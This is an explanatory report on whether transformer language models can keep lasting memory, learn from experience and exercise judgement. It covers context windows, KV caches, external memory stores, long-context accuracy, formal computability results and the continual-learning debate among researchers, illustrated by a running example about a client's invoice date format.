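# Can transformer language models form lasting memory, learn from experience and exercise judgement?

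## What is claimed about memory, experience and judgement in language models?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, most of which use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. People now use these systems to write software, draft contracts and answer medical questions. A common argument against letting them make important decisions is that they cannot keep memories, so they cannot learn from experience, and therefore never acquire the judgement that an experienced person brings to a hard case.

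That argument joins three claims, and critics emphasize different ones. Some focus on memory. Stefano Natangelo, a physician at the University of Milan, writes that systems based on language models "operate without a persistent state" and rebuild their context from scratch each time (Natangelo, 2025). Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found AMI Labs, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that he wanted systems that "have persistent memory". AMI Labs lists the same aim for its "new breed of AI systems".

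Others argue that language models do not learn from experience as people do. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) estimates that he spent more than a hundred hours building small tools out of language models, and concludes that they "don't get better over time the way a human would". Some critics question whether models can exercise judgement. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026) that a model cannot form beliefs, revise them or check its output against the world.

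Whether these claims stand or fall together depends on how the machinery works.

### Tokens, weights and the context window

Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns a sequence into probabilities. A large model has billions of them.

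Developers set a language model's weights by training it on an enormous amount of text, repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They then train it further, using human ratings or automatic checks to reward useful answers. After release, the weights are normally frozen, so using the model does not change them. Changing them requires more training on new data, which practitioners call fine-tuning. Some experimental designs instead update a few of the model's parameters during use, based on the input being processed. This is called test-time training.

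A transformer uses attention to draw on the text it is given. For each token, the network computes how relevant every earlier token is and mixes in information from the relevant ones, and it repeats this through many layers. If a conversation contains the remark "this client puts the day before the month" and, forty lines later, a date, the model can use the remark to interpret the date, but only because the remark is still in the text.

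A model's context window is the text it can take into account at once. In December 2025 Letta, a company that makes agent software, put the limit for leading models at 200,000 to 1 million tokens, and added that reasoning tends to degrade well before the window is full. Models can quickly pick up new things from text in the window. A model shown three examples of an unfamiliar notation will often handle a fourth correctly. This is called in-context learning, and it changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. When a session outgrows the window, software can keep it going by replacing the older text with a summary, a step known as compaction.

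A chatbot answers and stops, whereas an agent works in a loop. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent interprets an instruction, chooses an action, observes the result and updates its state. The software that runs this loop, called the harness, assembles the text for the context window, carries out the actions and stores any notes. A claim that holds for the model alone may fail for the complete system of model and harness.

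### Weights, stored state and experience

To keep track of which object someone is talking about, let θ stand for the weights and s for the stored state. The stored state is everything else the system keeps that can affect its later output, such as the conversation so far, a file of notes or a database. An experience e, such as a correction or a failed attempt, takes the system from (θ, s) to (θ′, s′) and may change θ, s, both or neither.

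When a frozen model keeps notes, only s changes. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, write this condition as θₜ = θ₀, meaning that after any number of sessions t, the weights are the ones the system started with. They also point out that, because the model's output depends on θ and on C, the text in the context window, something stored in s has no effect until the harness copies it into C. A change to θ, however, acts on every input, even when nothing is looked up.

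Letta uses nearly the same pair but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that updating the context is a genuine way for an agent to learn, because the agent's behaviour depends on both weights and context. Xu and colleagues accept that the whole system may improve, and even call external storage the right choice for products, but they deny that this is internalised learning. Both sides agree about the mechanics, as their notation shows, but the notation cannot resolve their disagreement. Researchers also combine updates to the weights and the context. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2026 conference paper, treats the parameters as "slow" weights and the optimised context as "fast" ones, and trains both.

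*Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) separates three layers in which learning can happen: the model, the harness and the context. In this report, the harness counts as part of s whenever experience can change it, for example when an agent rewrites its own standing instructions.

With these letters, a learning gain is a difference between two scores on the same task:

learning gain = score(θ′, s′) − score(θ, s)

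The first score is the system's result with its past experience available, and the second is its result without it. Continual learning requires more than a single positive gain. The system must keep improving through successive experiences while retaining what it could do before. Neural networks are bad at retaining earlier abilities, which can disappear when training on something new changes the weights. This is called catastrophic forgetting.

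### One invoice rule in four places

Suppose that on Monday an accountant tells an assistant that one client, Harrow, writes dates as year, day, month. On Friday she asks the assistant when Harrow issued the invoice dated 2026-04-09. The right answer is 4 September, but anyone who follows the international standard of year, month, day will read the date as 9 April, and may chase Harrow's customer for a payment that is not yet due.

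The rule could be in any of four places. These follow a taxonomy by Xu and colleagues, and the second column gives the taxonomy's name for each.

| Place | Name in the taxonomy | Part of the learner | What writes to it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Working | s | Each message and each token of output | Until the session ends or software condenses it |
| External store | Episodic | s | The harness, or the model through a save command | Until someone deletes or replaces it |
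| Pretrained weights | Semantic | θ | The developer's training before release | As long as that version of the model |
| Weights changed by the system's own experience | Experiential | θ | Training after release on what happened in use | Until further training overwrites it |

If Friday's question comes in the same conversation as Monday's remark, the model can use its context window to answer, but in a new conversation the remark is gone. Even within one week-long conversation, compaction may have left the rule out of the summary. Patel had this problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After compaction, it would often undo an optimisation that had taken effort, because the summary left out the reason for it.

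An external store can outlast the conversation. On Monday the harness saves a line such as "Harrow: year, day, month", and on Friday it finds the line and pastes it into the window. This can go wrong at three points, since the system has to write the note, retrieve it at the right moment and then apply it. Retrieval was the main worry in an early version of the memory claim, Second Thoughts' *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, a blog essay from about 2023. Its example is a household waiting for a repair technician. The useful memory is that the last technician had trouble parking, but a search by similarity of meaning might just as well return the last technician's name. The essay also objected that models could not edit or delete what they had stored. That part has aged badly, as agents now routinely revise their own notes. Writing the right note is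 still a weak point, at least according to Letta, which reported in June 2026 that models use context very well but "do not reliably create durable context for future tasks". (Letta sells a remedy, so some discount is in order.)

The pretrained weights cannot contain Monday's remark, because training ended before Monday. They do contain a great deal about dates and invoices, which sometimes helps. If the same invoice also shows the date 2026-25-08, the model can work out that Harrow does not use the standard order, since there is no month 25.

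Finally, someone could fine-tune the model on Monday's correction. If the training worked, the assistant would read the date correctly on Friday with no note and an empty context window. Xu and colleagues compare a stored note to a lesson in a diary, which helps only if the owner consults it, and a change to the model to a lesson that a person has absorbed and can use everywhere. But a clumsy update could make the assistant read other clients' dates in Harrow's order too, and it would be hard to undo. A note can be deleted, whereas Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of memory mechanisms, *Learning to Remember*, rate memory inside the model as harder to locate and correct, and as the weakest kind for auditing and deletion.

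Few products use this fourth place. Letta's December 2025 post named one notable exception, the code-completion model in the programming editor Cursor, whose developers keep updating the model's weights from users' feedback. But everyone's feedback goes into one shared model, so in an assistant run this way, the accountant's correction would be one piece of feedback among a great many and might never teach the system anything about Harrow. Engram, a start-up whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put a particular team's knowledge directly into a model's weights.

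### How the three claims come apart

"Memory" can mean any lasting change in θ or s. A system cannot accumulate experience without memory in this sense, because the improvement has to be stored somewhere. "Memory" can also mean a record of a particular event that the system can recover later, such as what the accountant said on Monday. The three claims are independent only if "memory" has this narrower meaning, which is also close to what most people mean when they say a chatbot has forgotten them.

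Taken narrowly, the claim that language models cannot form lasting memories is true of a frozen model on its own but false of a system that saves notes and retrieves them later. In October 2026, Han and colleagues still described conventional models as having static parameters and "weak mechanisms for preserving state across interactions". They were describing models without an added memory system, and the rest of their survey covers such systems.

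A system can have such a memory and still accumulate little experience. An assistant that files every conversation word for word could tell the accountant what she said on Monday, yet it might keep misreading new clients' dates and never start checking the format first. Looking up Harrow's rule does produce a learning gain on Harrow's invoices, so the line between remembering and learning is not sharp. Patel wants a broader kind of improvement than he sees in the models. His human editors notice many small things and get better at the whole job. He compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom makes one attempt, leaves at the first mistake, and is replaced by another who has only written notes to go on. The analogy is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words. A date format fits in one line, so the analogy is weaker there, and Patel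 himself makes an exception for software engineering because so much of it is text.

Conversely, Cursor's completion model improves based on what users accept and reject, but its weights hold no retrievable record of any one of those events. The narrow memory claim is therefore still true even though experience accumulates. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed also emphasize learning over record-keeping. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they explain that their company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

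In consequential decisions, judgement means choosing well under uncertainty when no rule settles the case, including knowing when not to decide. Part of it is calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. About 80 per cent of the answers a well-calibrated system gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Suppose the assistant has no note about Harrow and no second date to go by. It could answer "9 April" with full confidence, or it could notice that Harrow is a foreign company and the payment terms look odd for April, and ask the accountant which order Harrow uses. Asking is a small piece of good judgement, and it needs only the pretrained weights and the invoice in the context window. An assistant with a perfect archive and experience of a thousand invoices could still apply Harrow's rule to a newly acquired subsidiary without checking that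 it applies there.

Some critics accept that memory and judgement are separate questions. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, list seven differences between human and machine judgement. Only one, the "Experience fault", concerns memory: people draw on remembered events, and models on statistical associations. The other six concern perception, parsing, motivation, causal reasoning, awareness of one's own uncertainty, and values. External memory modules would not fix those, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues think such additions make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". If they are right, better memory would have no bearing on whether models can exercise judgement, but would make people more likely to trust them when they shouldn't.

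Their argument has a weak step, though. They say that people can refrain from judging while a model "must predict". A model must produce a next token, but its tokens can form a question or a refusal to answer. The authors reply that such phrases are only "linguistic constructions, not internal confidence signals". Researchers can measure whether a model's expressions of doubt track its actual errors, and they can do so in a single session, with no memory involved. Patel complains that models do not learn on the job, but he does not claim that they lack judgement. In the same essay, he describes reading their reasoning traces and finding that they break problems down, notice when a line of thought is failing and correct themselves.

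## Does the transformer design itself prevent lasting memory?

If the transformer itself rules out lasting memory, some step in its computation must do so. The computation is short enough to go through.

### How a transformer produces one token

Suppose it is still Monday. The remark that Harrow writes dates as year, day, month is in the assistant's context window, and the accountant has just asked about the invoice dated 2026-04-09. The software turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and includes information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

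In each layer, the model multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors. The query encodes what information would be useful at this position. The key encodes what the token offers for matching, and the value encodes what it passes on if it matches. The model compares the query q at the current position with the key kᵢ of every token up to that point, turns the results into weights, and uses them to mix the values:

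aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here q·kᵢ is the dot product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions, and d is the length of the vectors. If three tokens have scores (q·kᵢ / √d) of 3, 1 and 0, they get about 84, 11 and 4 per cent of the weight. The output is a weighted average. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), points out that statisticians have used the same operation since 1964, calling it kernel smoothing. He adds that human attention is selective, whereas this operation gives some weight to every available vector.

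Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with different matrices. A small network then transforms each vector separately and passes the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The remark about Harrow can affect the answer because its keys and values are available for every token the model writes, but this computation doesn't change any weights.

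### The KV cache and its cost

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as the text grows. Serving software therefore keeps them in a key-value (KV) cache and throws away the queries and other intermediate results. The cache is part of the stored state s, but the software could recompute all of it from the text and the weights.

It can be enormous. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Each token needs a key and a value for every head in every layer:

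2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

The cache for a million tokens takes up about 328 GB. A model of this shape has around 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at the same precision, so the cache for one conversation of that length would be more than twice the size of the model. The computation also grows. For the millionth token, the model must score a million keys in every head of every layer. Over the whole text, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, reaching about half a trillion in each of those heads.

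Engineers have cut these requirements drastically. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes models that alternate between two kinds of attention. One merges each short run of tokens (four, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, a post by Hugging Face, which hosts the model) into a single cache entry. It then scores the merged entries with a lightweight index and attends only to the best matches. The other merges much longer runs but attends to all of the results. Both also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of context, the cache takes about 2 per cent of the space needed by a common design with the same heads, head size and precision as the example above. At that ratio, 328 GB would become about 6.6 GB.

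*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that shares cache entries between layers and stores them as 4-bit numbers. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model, so a million tokens take less than 1 GB. Going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that such compression may blur fine details, because the model has older text only in compressed form.

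The operator decides what happens to the cache when the accountant closes the chat. DeepSeek's system keeps the main cache for at least 72 hours. A smaller part, which covers the most recent tokens, expires within minutes, but the system can approximately rebuild it by rerunning a short stretch of text. If she reopens the conversation on Tuesday, the software can load the saved cache and continue. By Friday the cache may be gone, but anyone who still has the transcript can recompute it. A new conversation doesn't benefit from the saved cache, because the software can reuse it only when the new request begins with the same tokens. Saving the cache therefore reduces computation but does not by itself carry a lesson from one conversation to another.

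### How accuracy changes as the context fills

A model that can hold a million tokens may still use them badly. The best-known early evidence is the "lost in the middle" effect, which researchers described in 2023. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), models did best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of the input, and accuracy fell by more than 30 per cent when it was in the middle. The models tested included GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3, both long obsolete.

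More recent tests still find that models lose accuracy as the context gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, and the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Much of the loss came from fabrication, where a model answers a question about something that is not in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air's fabrication rate rose from 3.4 to 12.4 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 41.7 to 53.9 per cent. Both models date from before 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to the strongest current systems. DeepSeek reports that its largest V4 model outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with a million tokens of context, but this ranking does not show how much accuracy either model loses as the context gets longer.

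Some writers treat the decline as a law. *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* (2026) makes it an axiom for every language model "that exists or is foreseeable". The paper estimates the decline at roughly 1 to 2 per cent per 100,000 tokens, based on about sixty sessions with models in the class of Anthropic's Opus, and more or less concedes that this estimate is informal. One of the 26 models in the document test is a counterexample to the axiom, since it lost nothing between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

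Competition from similar text may be a bigger problem than length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested how well five small open models retrieve a piece of evidence from surrounding filler. With neutral filler, four of the five kept an accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00 up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did so up to 32,000. When statements worded on the same template as the evidence replaced the neutral filler, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Across 126,473 trials, the amount of attention remaining on the evidence explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variance in the loss, while length explained only 2 to 8 per cent.

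Contrary evidence comes from experiments in which accuracy falls even when researchers mask the filler so that the model cannot attend to it. But the masking itself is a likelier cause than length alone. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* found that masking lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler did not lower it when the model could see it.

The attention formula helps explain why competition hurts. Suppose the relevant token scores 10 points higher than each filler token, which gives it about 22,000 times the weight of a filler token. It then gets about 85 per cent of the total weight among 4,000 tokens, and about 2 per cent among a million. But if nineteen other tokens score equally high, its share is only 5 per cent even among 4,000. For the accountant's assistant, date rules for twenty clients could therefore be a greater hazard than a long stretch of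 irrelevant correspondence. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the models in this experiment had at most 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may be much better at telling similar rules apart.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of the dilution. In a fixed transformer with L layers, changing one earlier token in a text of length n can change the final output by at most C(ln n)^(L−1)/n, where C depends on the model. This bound goes to zero as n grows, so any single remark eventually stops mattering. But the bound is far too loose to explain failures at the lengths people use, since with 80 layers and a million tokens the logarithmic factor alone is about 10⁹⁰. The proof also concerns ordinary attention, which spreads weight over every token, whereas some of DeepSeek's layers attend only to selected entries.

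### Which limits belong to the design?

In Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute says that "we've basically found the limits of transformers". The article reports on a survey of reasoning failures, many of which involve a model losing track of key information during a long task. Keeping nothing between tasks is a separate problem with a different cause.

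| Limit | Where it comes from | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Long contexts cost more memory and computation | Attention over all earlier tokens | Compressed or selective attention |
| Similar statements compete for weight | Attention as a weighted average | A cleaner context, and perhaps better training |
| Text outside the window has no effect | A finite context | A larger window, or software that puts the text back |
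| Use leaves the weights as they were | The choice to freeze them | Further training |
| A new conversation starts empty | The choice to clear the session | Saved text put into the new context |

A finite context limits what a transformer can remember, but a model that can write notes can get around some of that limit. Shalizi gives the example of a machine that prints 0s and 1s at random, except that 1s always come in blocks of even length. To predict the next symbol, an observer needs only a single bit of information, which is whether the current run of 1s is odd or even. A model with a fixed window cannot recover that bit once the run is longer than the window, because it can no longer see where the run started. Shalizi concludes that such models lack even one bit of persistent state. This is true if the model outputs only the sequence. A model that can also write notes could put "odd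 so far" into its own text and carry the bit forward indefinitely.

Developers freeze a transformer's weights before release, but the design does not require this. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, which changed the weights of the same network that users later run with its weights fixed. A transformer can therefore take in new information through its weights. Running the model forward does not write to the weights, however, so any such learning needs a separate procedure. Tomaso Poggio, a neuroscientist at MIT, makes this point in the chapter headings of a draft book, *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), where he calls the transformer "Read-Only" and names "online plasticity" as a frontier. Whether further training can add new knowledge without damaging old abilities depends on the training method and cannot be determined from the attention formula.

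### What the formal results prove

Some researchers have looked for a mathematical answer, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. In a workshop paper, Chen, Liang and Lin (2023) conclude that *Transformer-Based Large Language Models Are Not General Learners*. Poggio and Gabrieli Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, argue that such architectures can solve any problem a standard computer can.

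Chen and colleagues treat the language model as a universal circuit, a fixed circuit that takes a description of another circuit as part of its input and then does what that circuit would do. They show that a model whose size grows only polynomially with n cannot perform all basic operators, even on inputs much shorter than n. Part of the difficulty is probably that there are so many possible functions. Specifying an arbitrary function of k yes-or-no inputs takes 2ᵏ bits, so the description doubles in length with every input added. Any machine of limited size faces this problem, including a transformer.

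Their other, more specific negative result is that a model with a constant number of layers, and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of n, cannot faithfully execute prompts of complexity n. A constant number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it produces a token. Writing out intermediate steps loosens this limit, because the model goes through all its layers again for each token. According to Qiao and colleagues, earlier work established that log-precision transformers that write out steps this way can solve any polynomial-time problem, a class that includes most everyday computing.

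Poggio's argument starts from associative memory, which finds stored items by their similarity to a query instead of by an address. *From Associative Memories to Powerful Machines*, an earlier memo by Poggio, compares such networks to look-up tables and suggests that adding recurrence and hidden states turns them into powerful computing machines. The newer argument therefore adds a loop. The machine forms a query from its current state, retrieves a mix of relevant entries through attention, computes a new state with the feed-forward network, and repeats. Poggio and Gabrieli Buchet conclude that the combination is Turing complete, meaning that anything a computer can compute, some machine of this kind can compute too. They add the condition "given enough time and memory", but a deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision.

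Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, show how much depends on that condition. Many proofs of Turing completeness let the window or the precision grow with the input, so they describe a family of ever larger models rather than one deployable model. When the model is fixed, what the system can compute depends heavily on the software that manages its context. If the software replaces old text with a summary whenever the window fills, the system is no more powerful than a machine with constant working memory, and cannot check additions of unlimited length. If the software slides the window along a queue and appends each new token to the end, the system's working memory grows in proportion to its input. If the model can freely read and write a store, the system is Turing complete.

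The result about summaries is a weak objection to compaction in practice, because the constant is enormous. A window of a million tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^5,000,000 possible contents. A summary that left out the reason for an optimisation is enough to explain why Patel's programming agent undid it after compaction. Good summaries can support long computations. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brosamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves that with summarised reasoning, the context a computation needs grows with its working memory and not with its number of steps. *PENCIL* (2025) put a similar idea into practice with a small transformer that learned to erase finished steps of its reasoning. With 25 million parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens, it reached 97 per cent accuracy on Einstein's puzzle, a logic problem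 in which many clues constrain one another.

Qiao and colleagues make the same distinction between model and system. They prove that no fixed transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, but that for any Turing machine there is an agent that reproduces it, made of transformers with a memory and simple tools. In a small test with 1,300 arithmetic expressions, they compared an agent that worked one step at a time and saved each result with the same model giving a single answer. At 30 operations, the agent scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher, depending on the model. On short expressions it sometimes did no better, because each extra step was another chance to fail. With one model, GLM4.5-air, mathematical failures fell from 341 to 126, but truncated or badly formatted outputs rose from 11 to 90.

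These results do not settle whether a deployed system can learn. Chen and colleagues limit what a model of a given size can compute, but a system can improve its score on Harrow's invoices while staying within that limit. The positive theorems establish that suitable parameters exist, but not that training or use would ever reach them. In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, for example, Li and Wang (2026) state that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine "with proper parameters". Cui and colleagues warn that Turing completeness does not show whether a model can acquire a solution or use it robustly. An ordinary laptop can run programs that learn, although its finite memory means that it is not strictly Turing complete. Unlimited memory would make it Turing complete, but it would still need such a program to learn.

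## Who thinks the limit is fundamental, and who thinks it is engineering?

Most of the debate over whether language models will learn from experience is about that missing program, and few of the people in it blame the transformer itself. Even Patel, who did much to popularise the complaint, writes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that architecture does not seem to be the fundamental bottleneck.

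### Practice, feedback and generalization

Patel's original argument, published in June 2025 (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), is about employment. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small efficiencies with practice. A model can do some of this within a session. When he drafted an essay with one and rewrote its bad early paragraphs, its next suggestions were better. But the model loses that understanding when the session ends, and Patel doubts that a written summary can preserve much of it. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts, would need a purpose-built practice environment for each part of an editor's job, which his human editors did not need. He therefore expected that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken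 of Anthropic had told him that even if progress stopped, companies could automate such jobs within five years by collecting data on them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay but not with its argument about reinforcement learning. In a comment beneath it, he suggested that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that developers could train a model on the same signals. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also guessed that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

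Greenblatt may well be right about the podcasting tasks. But a difference of degree can still be enormous, and Patel's 2026 essay estimates that models in training learn a millionth as much from each example as a person does. This hardly matters in programming, because a thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same task on identical copies of the software. But nobody can rerun a court case or an election a thousand times, and the result may arrive months after the decisions that produced it. Patel thinks models will struggle to master such work until they can learn from a few real attempts.

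Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that continual learning is important, according to *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), from the AI news outlet Transformer. But he emphasizes generalization. In November 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that models generalize "dramatically worse than people", and called this very fundamental. He also suggested, in the transcript published as *Ilya Sutskever*, that test results might hide the problem because researchers take ideas for training tasks from the tests they want a new model to do well on, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. If he is right, storing more experience would help only to a limited extent, because the lessons a model recorded in its notes would still be narrow.

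Optimists reply that poor learning during training matters little, since developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. In their view, the finished model's ability to learn within a session matters more, and Patel concedes that this ability is clearly improving.

### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed give a more general reason why a model should keep learning after its release. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, they call it the "big world hypothesis". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can hold only an approximation of it. The agent will eventually meet something the approximation does not fit, and so it has to keep updating. More synthetic training data cannot remove this need, because whatever generates the data is also much simpler than the world. Sutton objects to the phrase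 "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual.

He thinks neural networks are capable of it. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", using the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop, and Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts. He objects to how companies train and use language models, which he says represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

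The hypothesis doesn't specify what has to be updated. Training missed Harrow's date order, but a one-line note can supply it without changing θ. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a related answer when Patel put Sutton's view to him in February 2026. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports him as saying that language models start out as blank slates in ways that people do not, that in-context learning falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning, and that the puzzle is interesting but probably doesn't matter. Sutton's conclusion about weights also depends on the premise that an agent must learn more than its notes and context window can hold, or things too hard to put into words.

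### Can a frozen model imitate a learner?

One argument for a deep limit does depend on the transformer being frozen. Suppose a small network learns a video game by trial and error. Over a million moves it repeatedly changes its own weights, and each change builds on earlier ones. Researchers then train a transformer to predict the small network's moves throughout the run, freeze its weights and let it play. The argument is about whether the frozen transformer will go on to find strategies that it never saw the small network use.

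The argument is that a transformer trained to imitate another network as it learns to play a game won't learn how to improve as that network does. It would have to reproduce, using only its activations (the temporary numbers it computes while running), what the other network achieves by changing its weights millions of times. An ideal imitator that could search every possible program would eventually find the learning rule, but a transformer can find only the closest match that its own layers can compute. That will probably be a copy of the player at various levels of skill. Similarly, a language model trained on human writing could imitate an expert, or a student a month into a course, but not the process by which people spend years building a new field.

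However, a language model can write out intermediate steps, so it does not have to do all this in one pass. It could work out a new concept, explain it in its notes and build on the explanation.

Defenders of the argument respond by imagining a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. They argue that because the model's weights are frozen, it has to work through all of these concepts for every token it writes, within a fixed number of layers. Any notes it writes are more text that it has to process in the same way. Opponents reply that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that its early layers absorb quickly. The theorems on Turing completeness don't establish whether training would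 find such a method.

Researchers could run both thought experiments. For the game, they could end the training data before the teacher reaches its best play and see whether the imitator keeps improving. Some published imitators appear to improve on their teachers, but in at least one case the training data probably included the same teacher playing well later in the run. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests a test close to the textbook experiment, which would measure progress by how fast an AI trained only on text up to 1700 could work out general relativity.

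Recent mathematics offers some indirect evidence. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recounts how an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. The imitation argument predicts roughly this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that software can check a proof and cannot easily check whether a question is powerful. The imitation argument also covers only part of how models learn, because developers now train them by reinforcement as well as imitation. If there is a limit, it lies well beyond some of the hardest problems mathematicians had set themselves.

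### Six months in a context window

In August 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", as Transformer reports. By February 2026, in an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, he was questioning whether anyone needed to solve it. According to one listener's published notes, *Dario Amodei*, he argued that broad pretraining plus a context window of a million tokens already covers most of what people mean by learning on the job.

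The most modest version of this view is sometimes called prosaic continual learning. Its first premise is that a new employee mostly learns facts about one workplace, such as what the boss likes, where the files are and why someone made a particular decision. Models already use such facts well when they are in the context window. So at the end of each task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in its context window and longer documentation that it can look up. Every few months, a better model takes over these records and tidies them. If the operator reserves half of a million-token window for memories and the model adds 2,000 tokens each working day, the space lasts 250 working days, or about a year.

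*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay that surveys both routes, compares this to building aeroplanes without flapping wings. But its author suspects that in-context learning only recombines representations the model already has, which is enough for Harrow's dates, whereas changing the weights could create new representations.

Patel describes a bolder version before rejecting it. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become useful, so the idea is to fit six months of experience into the context window. Whether this is practical depends heavily on the job. Someone who read at 250 words a minute through six months of 40-hour weeks would take in about 20 million tokens, twenty times what a million-token window holds, and good summaries might close that gap. Patel puts an hour of video at around a million tokens, so six months of video would come to about a billion.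 The prosaic route therefore looks much more promising for the accountant's assistant than for Patel's video editor.

Patel's main objection is that a growing cache is a wasteful way to store what a model learns. By his figures, Llama 3 70B's cache stores 35 million times as much per token of context as its weights store per token of training data. He thinks compressing training data into weights is valuable in itself, because it forces a learner to keep general lessons and drop the details. The gap has narrowed, and would be about 95,000-fold using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's much smaller main cache and his figure for training data. However, a ratio of storage sizes doesn't show which system has learned more.

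Patel wants developers to train the lessons of each session back into the weights. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he hosted three people who build or train models, including Charlie O'Neill of the training platform Baseten. The journalist 张雅琦 (Zhang Yaqi) reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远* (2026) that O'Neill said a method of the kind Patel favours causes catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

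### How the predictions have fared

| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, 2025 | Reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026, able to do someone's taxes from start to finish | Probably late |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds of AI doing his business's taxes by 2028, and of learning any white-collar job as a person does by 2032 | Not due |
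| Daniel Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028 | Not due |
| Patel, December 2025 | In 2026, labs will probably release something they call continual learning; the human level may take 5 to 10 years more | First part roughly right; second not due |
| Douglas, by January 2026 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Missed, unless notes and long contexts count |
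| Patel, June 2026 | By the end of 2027, an AI works beside someone for a week, then trains on what it learned | Not due |

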